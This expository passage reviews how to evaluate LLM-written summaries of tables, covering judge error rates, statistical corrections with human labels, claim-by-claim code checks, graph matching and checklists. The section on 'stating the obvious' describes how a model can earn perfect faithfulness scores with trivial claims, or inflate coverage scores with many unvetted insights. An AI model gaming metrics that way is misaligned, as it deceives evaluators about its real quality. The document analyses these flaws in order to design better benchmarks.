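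High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. The judge in the table gives the right verdict on 96% of A's summaries and 86.5% of B's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with agreement rate g can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − g in either direction. At 85% agreement, two models' scores would have to differ by more than 30 percentage points before anyone could be sure of their order from the agreement rate alone. That is a worst case, but the leading models on a benchmark often differ by only a point or two.

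### Correcting with a small human-labelled sample

In practice, the builders of a benchmark can have the judge grade everything and have people grade a small random sample. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the sample to estimate the judge's bias:

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 of B's summaries and passes 68.5% of them. People then check 200 others. The judge passes 137 of these and the people pass 110, so the average difference is (110 − 137)/200 = −0.135. The corrected score is 0.685 − 0.135 = 0.55.

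The corrected score is right on average, but it is uncertain because the bias estimate comes from only 200 summaries. Its 95% margin is about 0.048. If the builders had ignored the judge and used only the 200 human verdicts, the margin would have been 0.069. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore helped about as much as another 200 human verdicts would have. Even with separate samples of 200 for A and B, the true gap of 0.05 would be only about 1.7 standard errors, which isn't enough to be confident that A is better.

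To make better use of a small sample, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's score and the judge's error rates together, but let the error rates vary only within a range that the human labels make plausible. For B, the judge accepted 27 of the 90 summaries that people found wrong, so the method's default setting would restrict the false accept rate to between about 0.25 and 0.36. This restriction reduces random error but can introduce a little bias if the true rate is outside the range. The mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when they also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest.

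### Why a judge may be worth no more than twice the labels

Dorner and colleagues asked how much human grading any such correction could save. In their set-up, people grade a random sample of outputs as pass or fail, and the judge does the same for that sample and any number of other outputs. The correction must be unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples, and it may use only these grades, without modelling what makes some inputs harder than others.

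They first prove that no correction of this kind beats an optimally weighted version of prediction-powered inference. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, each human label becomes worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²) labels

Their main theorem applies when the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are correct and g the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. If 0.5 ≤ g ≤ b, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Adding the judge's verdicts, however many, is then at best equivalent to doubling the number of human labels.

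Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right, and the judge gives the right verdict on 88% of the correct outputs and 88% of the wrong ones. It fails 88 of the 100 wrong outputs, but it also fails 108 of the 900 correct ones. More than half of its "fail" verdicts are therefore wrong, so a "fail" is weak evidence that the output is bad. The formula gives a value of about 1.5, so 500 human labels with this judge are about as informative as 750 without it.

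Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving on two real benchmarks, one with multiple-choice questions and one with chatbot replies. The saving stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of a pass or fail increased the saving somewhat, but it still stayed below a factor of two for the strongest model they tested, which was better than the judge.

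For table summaries, a judge may be able to stretch human labels further than the theorem's factor of two, because that limit applies when judging is about as hard as the task. Dorner and colleagues note that the limit rises in proportion if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, so half as many mistakes would allow a factor of up to four. Checking a given claim against a table is probably easier than writing a good summary of it. Zhu's judge was right on about 95% of its verdicts, while the answers contained only 54.5% of the claims. Given the judge's error rates, the formula allows each human label to be worth up to 5.6 labels, but the real gain would be smaller because verdicts on the same answer aren't independent. Choosing which summary is more useful to a particular reader may be no easier than writing one, so a factor of two is a more realistic guide for that task.

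### What a correction means without a gold label

All of these methods move the judge's score towards the human labels, so the result can only be as accurate as the labels. Suppose 70% of a model's summaries are entirely faithful, and a strict judge correctly scores the model at 70%. If raters also pass some summaries that contain a single false sentence, and so pass 80% overall, the correction will raise the judge's score to 80%. Collecting more labels from the same raters would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

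For factual questions, a table benchmark could avoid this problem by taking true summaries and changing a region or a figure, as in S3. The right verdicts would then be known in advance, as they were in Zhu, where the answers were constructed for the test. This would give a false accept rate without relying on anyone's overall impression. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make, so the builders would still need careful human checks of some real outputs.

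For indeterminate questions, which have no correct verdict, a correction based on human labels can still estimate how a particular group of people would answer. If six in ten finance directors would call a summary useful, the true value for that group is 0.6. To estimate the average over many summaries, the builders don't need a panel for each one, because asking one randomly chosen finance director per summary gives the right result on average.

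The builders do have to decide what they want to measure. In the earlier example, ten people rated S1 and S2, and both summaries got six forced votes for "yes" and four for "no", so the average vote is 0.60. If the builders turn each set of votes into a majority label, both summaries pass and the score is 1.00. If they count the share of people who find "yes" reasonable, S1 gets 1.0 and S2 gets 0.6, which averages 0.80. Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference normally treats a single forced choice as the gold label, so its target would be 0.60. That is a sensible target for predicting how people will vote, but a poor one for finding out how many summaries nobody would object to.

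## Splitting a summary into claims that can be checked

People and LLM judges both struggle to give a whole summary one sound verdict, but much of the grading doesn't need one. According to the fourth premise in the case for exclusion, subjective LLM grading is all that remains when a task has no unique answer. Yet S1, S2 and S3 consist almost entirely of arithmetic about the sales table, and a program can check arithmetic. The procedure has four steps:

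1. Split the summary into single claims.
2. Turn each claim into a calculation on the table.
3. Run the calculation.
4. Count the claims that pass.

| Summary | Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Total sales were 560 in 2025 | 150 + 190 + 120 + 100 = 560 | Pass |
| S1 | Total sales rose 12% | 560 / 500 − 1 = 12% | Pass |
| S1 | East grew fastest | North 25%, South −5%, East 50%, West 0% | Pass |
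| S1 | East grew by 50% | 120 / 80 − 1 = 50% | Pass |
| S2 | South was the largest region in both years | 200 and 190 are the highest regional figures | Pass |
| S2 | South's sales fell 5% | 190 / 200 − 1 = −5% | Pass |
| S3 | Total sales were 560 in 2025 | Same as for S1 | Pass |
| S3 | Total sales rose 12% | Same as for S1 | Pass |
| S3 | South grew fastest | East grew fastest | Fail |
| S3 | South grew by 50% | 190 / 200 − 1 = −5% | Fail |

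S1 gets four out of four, S2 two out of two and S3 two out of four. With S1 as the reference, ROUGE-1 gave S3 0.91 and S2 only 0.10, so checking claims avoids the worst mistake made by counting words, which was ranking S3 above S2. Checking claims also needs no reference summary. But we can't use it to decide whether S1 or S2 is better, because both have perfect scores.

### Where one claim ends and the next begins

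The score depends on how the grader splits the text. S3 passes two of the four claims above, or 50%. If the grader counts "sales rose" as a separate claim, S3 passes three out of five, or 60%. If the grader instead counts "South's sales grew" separately, S3 passes two out of five, or 40%. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) gives evidence that the splitting method changes how well supported a text appears. A benchmark therefore has to split every model's summaries the same way.

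Researchers don't fully agree on what counts as a single claim. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines it as a statement of one fact that can't be divided further without losing meaning and that makes sense on its own. The second requirement matters for S3 because a grader can't check "by 50%" by itself. If the grader expands it to "one region grew by 50%", the claim passes because East grew by that much.

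Splitting too finely can also hide errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Both claims are trivially true, so checking them would not reveal a wrong birth year.

### Turning claims into code

MMTU's software grades SQL by running it, and we can also check the sentences in a summary by running code. For the claim that South grew fastest, a short function can divide each region's 2025 sales by its 2024 sales and test whether South has the highest ratio.

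In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried this on 100 invented tables about subjects such as health care and retail, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. Four open models each wrote 20 statements about every table, using words like "all", "some", "most" and "no". One statement was that everyone in a table had a systolic blood pressure between 112 and 156. Each model then wrote a Python function to test each of its own statements. It was given the column headings but not the values, so that it had to write a general test instead of relying on particular figures.

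The researchers then labelled the statements about 30 tables per model by hand. The functions' verdicts matched 91.2% of these labels. The counts in the last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages, using 600 statements per model.

| Model | True according to people | True according to the code | True statements marked false | False statements marked true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
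| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 46.7% | 90 of 338 | 32 of 262 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% | 68.3% | 46 of 452 | 4 of 148 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.3% | 89.0% | 22 of 554 | 2 of 46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.5% | 94.3% | 14 of 579 | 1 of 21 |

Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that the code marked false. Eida and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores are lower bounds. That holds for these four models, but partly because most of their statements were true. The code wrongly rejected 8.9% of the true statements and wrongly accepted 8.2% of the false ones. At those rates, it would overstate the accuracy of a model whose statements were true less than about half the time.

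The errors came from translating words into code. Some functions treated "most" as "all", so a single exception made them return "false". Others treated "X or Y" as "X and Y". In at least eight cases, the function reported no violations but still returned "false".

The sales table could cause another such error. A function that checks whether South stayed the largest region has to exclude the "Total" row, or it will return "Total" as the largest and reject a true claim. A model given only the headings can't detect that row.

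Having each model check its own statements is the weakest part of the design. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the worst statements and the worst functions, so the gap between it and GPT-OSS-120B grew from 40 points when humans labelled the statements to 48 when code checked them. A model could also misread a column the same way in a statement and in its function, so the false statement would pass. A benchmark could reduce both problems by having one strong model write all the functions. The tables were also small and tidy, and each model's results leave out between 5 and 22 of the 100 tables because the model failed to produce statements or working code.

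Even so, a function is easier to audit than a judge's overall impression. Anyone can read it, see that it treats "most" as "all", correct it and run it again. It also gives the same verdict every time until someone changes it.

Some claims cannot be checked by any calculation on the table, such as the earlier one that East grew because a competitor closed its shops. One set of prompts in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) therefore allows a third verdict, "not verifiable", for claims the table lacks the information to check. Under a strict rule of faithfulness, such claims fail.

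### Comparing numbers and dates

A simpler method is to check only the numbers in a summary, without splitting it into claims. In *StructText*, Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write short reports about individual table rows. They used a conventional language parser and pattern matching to find the numbers in each report, then compared them with the numbers in the row, allowing a difference of 0.1% for rounding. For company filings, 94% of the numbers in the reports were also in the data, and the reports included 92% of the numbers in the data.

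Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that this tests only whether a number occurs in the table, not whether the text uses it correctly. S1 and S3 contain the same three numbers (12, 560 and 50), so they would get the same score. That score would be low because only 560 appears in the sales table, while the other two are calculated percentages. A summary that attributed North's sales figure to South would pass.

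The tolerance is also strict for a summary. One row gives Apple's revenue as $265.595 billion, and the software would count rounding this to $266 billion as an error, even though the difference is only 0.15%. One report was also marked down for correctly giving the fiscal year as 2024, because the year wasn't in the relevant columns. The method works much better for text that copies figures than for text that interprets them.

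### Comparing graphs

*TABREX* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2025) grades tables that a model has produced from a text, so it is more relevant to augmentation than to summaries. It breaks both the text and the table into three-part facts, such as (East, 2025 sales, 120), which together form a graph. An LLM extracts the facts from the text. A fixed rule converts the table, taking the first part from the row, the second from the column heading and the third from the cell.

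The next step is to match the two sets. A rule pairs facts with the same subject and property, and an LLM looks for matches among the rest, such as "GDP growth (YoY)" and "growth rate 2021". The score then penalises facts missing from the table, extra facts that the text doesn't support, and numbers that differ.

To test the measure, Anvekar and colleagues made 12 altered versions of each of 710 tables. Half of the alterations were harmless, such as reordering rows, and half changed the content. Human annotators ranked the versions by how faithful they were to the original. The measure's rankings correlated with the human rankings at 0.75 by Spearman's rank coefficient and 0.64 by Kendall's. ROUGE-L, a relative of ROUGE-1, scored only 0.31 and 0.27, even though it could compare each version with the original table.

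TabXEval, an LLM-based measure that also sees the original, scored higher than the graph method, at 0.80 and 0.72. The graph method was the better of the two that worked without a reference table. These figures come from planted errors, not real mistakes.

Choosing the weights in the penalty takes judgement, because they can change which table scores better. Suppose a text contains eight facts. Table A omits two of them, while table B includes all eight and adds two that the text doesn't support. If we count only cells and weight both errors equally, each table gets a penalty of 2/8. Doubling the weight for unsupported facts puts A ahead, and doubling the weight for omissions puts B ahead. Anvekar and colleagues suggest that finance may need a heavier weight on unsupported facts, and clinical data a heavier weight on omissions.

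### True facts with a false link

Splitting can hide an error in how a summary connects its facts. For example, a summary might contain the sentence "East grew by 50%, which lifted total sales by 12%." Both figures are correct, but East's increase of 40 lifted the total by only 8%. A grader that checks the two figures as separate claims will pass both.

*LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in summaries of financial documents that mix text and tables. Its measure treats a figure and its explanation as one claim when the summary links them. An LLM judge scores the figure, the explanation and the link separately, and the claim gets the lowest of the three scores. In the example about East, the false link would lower the whole claim's score.

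They compared the judge's scores with those of three human annotators, using claims from 150 summaries. The correlations were 0.63 for links, 0.52 for figures and a low 0.31 for explanations. The correlation for links was much higher than those of two general measures of factual consistency. The judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, an old model, and a newer one might do better. People also probably disagree more about whether an explanation goes too far than about whether a number is right.

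None of the four methods removes the LLM entirely:

| Work | Done by conventional software | Done by an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Eida and colleagues | Running the functions | Writing the functions |
| Kashyap and colleagues | Finding and comparing numbers | Finding dates |
| Anvekar and colleagues | Converting the table and making the easy matches | Converting the text and making the other matches |
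| Zhou and colleagues | Combining the scores | Splitting the summary and scoring the claims |

Checking a summary claim by claim still requires judgement, but on smaller questions, such as whether a function tests the right thing or whether two headings mean the same thing. Most of these questions have a right answer, so people can check an LLM's answers against gold labels.

### The reward for stating the obvious

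A model can get a perfect score by making only safe claims. The summary "The table covers four regions. East is one of them. West's sales did not change" scores 100%, while a useful summary with nine correct claims and one mistake scores 90%. In an example from *Core* (2024), a model asked to write a biography of Joe Biden can earn full marks for factual precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

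Zhou and colleagues found something similar on a set of Chinese financial documents, where the highest faithfulness score went to TextRank, a 2004 method that copies sentences from the source. They attributed this to TextRank making fewer claims. Their own method scored lower on faithfulness but was better at picking out the numbers that human writers had included, with a score of 27 out of 100 against TextRank's 21.

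*Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and distinct. Removing repeated claims is fairly easy, but whether a claim is informative depends on the reader. For example, the manager of the West region may well want to know that its sales didn't change.

Another option is to score coverage, but this requires deciding what a summary should cover. Eida and colleagues measure the share of rows and columns that a set of statements mentions. All four models covered at least 92% of the rows, but this is easy to achieve because one statement about "all patients" covers every row. Zhou and colleagues count how many of a reference summary's claims the model's summary includes. With S1 as the reference, S2 would cover none of the claims.

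Scoring coverage alone creates the opposite incentive. *Data Analysis in the Wild* matches each insight in its answer key to the closest one in the model's output and averages the similarity scores. Extra insights, even false ones, don't lower the score, so a model can gain by writing as many as possible. A benchmark needs to measure both accuracy and coverage, preferably with a word limit.

### Deciding in advance which facts matter

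Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, fix the list of facts before anyone sees a summary. An LLM extracts facts and questions from the source and labels each one as a main point or a supporting detail. Every summary of that source then faces the same list. Their score for facts is

(main facts included / all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts included / all supporting facts)

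If the reader is an investor, the main facts are that total sales rose 12% to 560 and that East grew fastest, by 50%. The supporting facts are that South stayed the largest region and that its sales fell 5%. With these labels, S1 scores 1 and S2 scores 0. If the reader is instead the head of the South region, we swap the labels, and S1 scores 0 and S2 scores 1. Once someone has labelled the facts, we can use the formula to choose between S1 and S2.

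For the investor, S3 scores 0.5 because it includes one of the main facts, so it beats S2, even though S2 is true. The score therefore needs a separate check on faithfulness, which Fahimi and colleagues also measure. It also penalizes detail severely. Adding "South stayed the largest region" to S1 would halve its score.

They developed the measure because scores from ordinary LLM judges no longer distinguished between the models. On 445 contracts, average scores for avoiding invented content, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by only about 0.002 across eight models. Scores for preserving facts, questions and details of named entities varied by 0.32 to 0.48.

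A wide range of scores doesn't show that a measure ranks the models correctly, and Fahimi and colleagues haven't yet compared theirs with human preferences. On a set of software screenshots, summaries written by people got a lower question score than those from all eight models. The people may have written worse summaries, or the score may reward the wrong things. GPT-4.1 both made the lists and graded the summaries, and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, came first on all three scores for contracts. GPT-4.1-mini may be better at summarizing contracts, or GPT-4.1 may give higher scores to summaries that make choices similar to its own.

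A fixed list can also mislead a judge if it is incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to spot answers that cited technical standards after newer ones had replaced them. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 when it saw only descriptions of the old and new standards, but 1 when it also saw a record that omitted the replacement and listed the old standard as still in force. GPT-5.5 caught 23 without the record and 9 with it. A list of key facts is a different kind of record, but it would be safer to use it only to check coverage and to check the truth of each claim against the table.

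### Questions that a reader needs answered

Instead of listing facts, a benchmark's builders can list questions that a particular reader should be able to answer from the summary alone.

| Reader | Question | Answer from the table | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | How did total sales change? | Up 12% | Right | No answer | Right |
| Investor | Which region grew fastest? | East | Right | No answer | Wrong |
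| Head of South | How did South's sales change? | Down 5% | No answer | Right | Wrong |
| Head of South | Is South still the largest region? | Yes | No answer | Right | No answer |

The summary still has many acceptable forms, but stating its purpose lets us ask questions that each have one right answer, which a script can calculate from the table. An LLM still has to find the answers in the summary, but it doesn't have to decide how good the summary is. Wang and colleagues graded literature tables in a similar way, but took their questions from one existing table instead of from a reader.

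A checklist is a similar method whose items ask about the summary itself, such as "Does it state that South's sales fell 5%?" A strict judge might fail a summary on that item if it reports a fall from 200 to 190 instead, but either form answers the question "How did South's sales change?" Fahimi and colleagues found that every model scored higher on questions than on facts. They explain that a summary gets credit for a question whenever it supplies enough information to answer it, but for a fact only if it conveys that fact.

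Checklists can cover requirements that reader questions miss, such as a word limit or a ban on unsupported causes, but they also make it easy to reintroduce vague criteria. According to *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), words like "clear" and "comprehensive" lead to inconsistent grading unless the checklist ties them to something objective.

### How checklists did on real summaries

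*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested checklists on two sets of texts that people had already labelled. SummEdits contained summaries of chats and meetings, and RAGTruth contained equal numbers of news summaries and answers to questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged each text either with a free verdict or with a checklist of general questions about faithfulness. A text had to pass every question on the checklist.

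| Method | SummEdits: good texts passed | SummEdits: faulty texts caught | RAGTruth: good texts passed | RAGTruth: faulty texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Longer checklists caught somewhat more faults but failed many more good texts. On RAGTruth, the average of the two rates (faulty texts caught and good texts passed) fell from 84% with a free verdict to 68% with ten checks. This is partly because a good text has to pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good texts, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good texts pass them all (0.95^10). Some of the checks were also too strict. One rejected any inference beyond what the source directly stated, although the human annotators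 had accepted light inferences.

The same judge still had to form an impression of the whole text for each of the ten questions, and no code was involved, so these results don't count against checking claims one by one. They are a good reason to test a checklist on human-labelled summaries before using it. On RAGTruth, an LLM rewrote the ten checks after seeing 48 labelled examples. The share of good texts passed then rose from 43% to 71% on other examples, while the share of faults caught barely changed. When the LLM later reviewed its own checklist without labels, the share of good texts passed fell to 46%.

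### Repeatable grading for a chosen purpose

Asgari and colleagues' other experiment, on invented computer security reports, provides the clearest evidence that a fixed standard makes grading repeatable. With a general scale from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as a pass, three Claude models passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports. With a short checklist a researcher had written for the task, all three passed between 95.8% and 100%. The models come from one company, so judges from different developers might agree less.

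An LLM-written checklist was just as repeatable, but the three judges passed between 0% and 4.2% of the correct reports with it, because it required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix the problems. Agreement between judges therefore doesn't show that a checklist has the right criteria.

Asking an LLM to guess what a reader needs doesn't seem to solve this. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people, including researchers, nurses and students, who described their background and asked questions from their own work. For each of 140 questions, two LLMs wrote four summaries of the same research abstracts, and the person who asked the question chose between pairs of them.

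None of the automatic measures predicted these choices well. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored between −0.18 and 0.17. For one measure, an LLM listed the reader's likely needs and counted how many the summary met. This measure scored −0.15 with one judge and −0.09 with the other.

The judges, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Prometheus 7B, were weak by current standards. The four summaries also drew on the same abstracts, so many pairs may have differed more in style than in content. More importantly, Cachola and colleagues didn't ask readers to write their own lists of needs, so their study is fairly good evidence only against letting a weak LLM come up with the list.

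Such a list can come from readers' feedback. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) describes how feedback from users of an AI medical scribe was turned into a checklist for the notes it writes about appointments. Using data from more than 21,000 appointments, the researchers found that this checklist predicted human ratings better than the alternatives they tried. Someone building a table benchmark could make a checklist from finance directors' feedback in the same way.

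Someone would still have to choose whose needs count. In the table of questions above, S1 answers all of the investor's questions and none of the head of South's, and S2 does the reverse. If a benchmark gives the two readers equal weight, S1 and S2 tie at 50%. If it gives the investor 70% of the weight, S1 scores 70% and S2 scores 30%. Anyone can repeat either calculation, but the sales table doesn't determine the weights, so the benchmark's builders have to choose them and publish their choice, or report a separate score for each reader.
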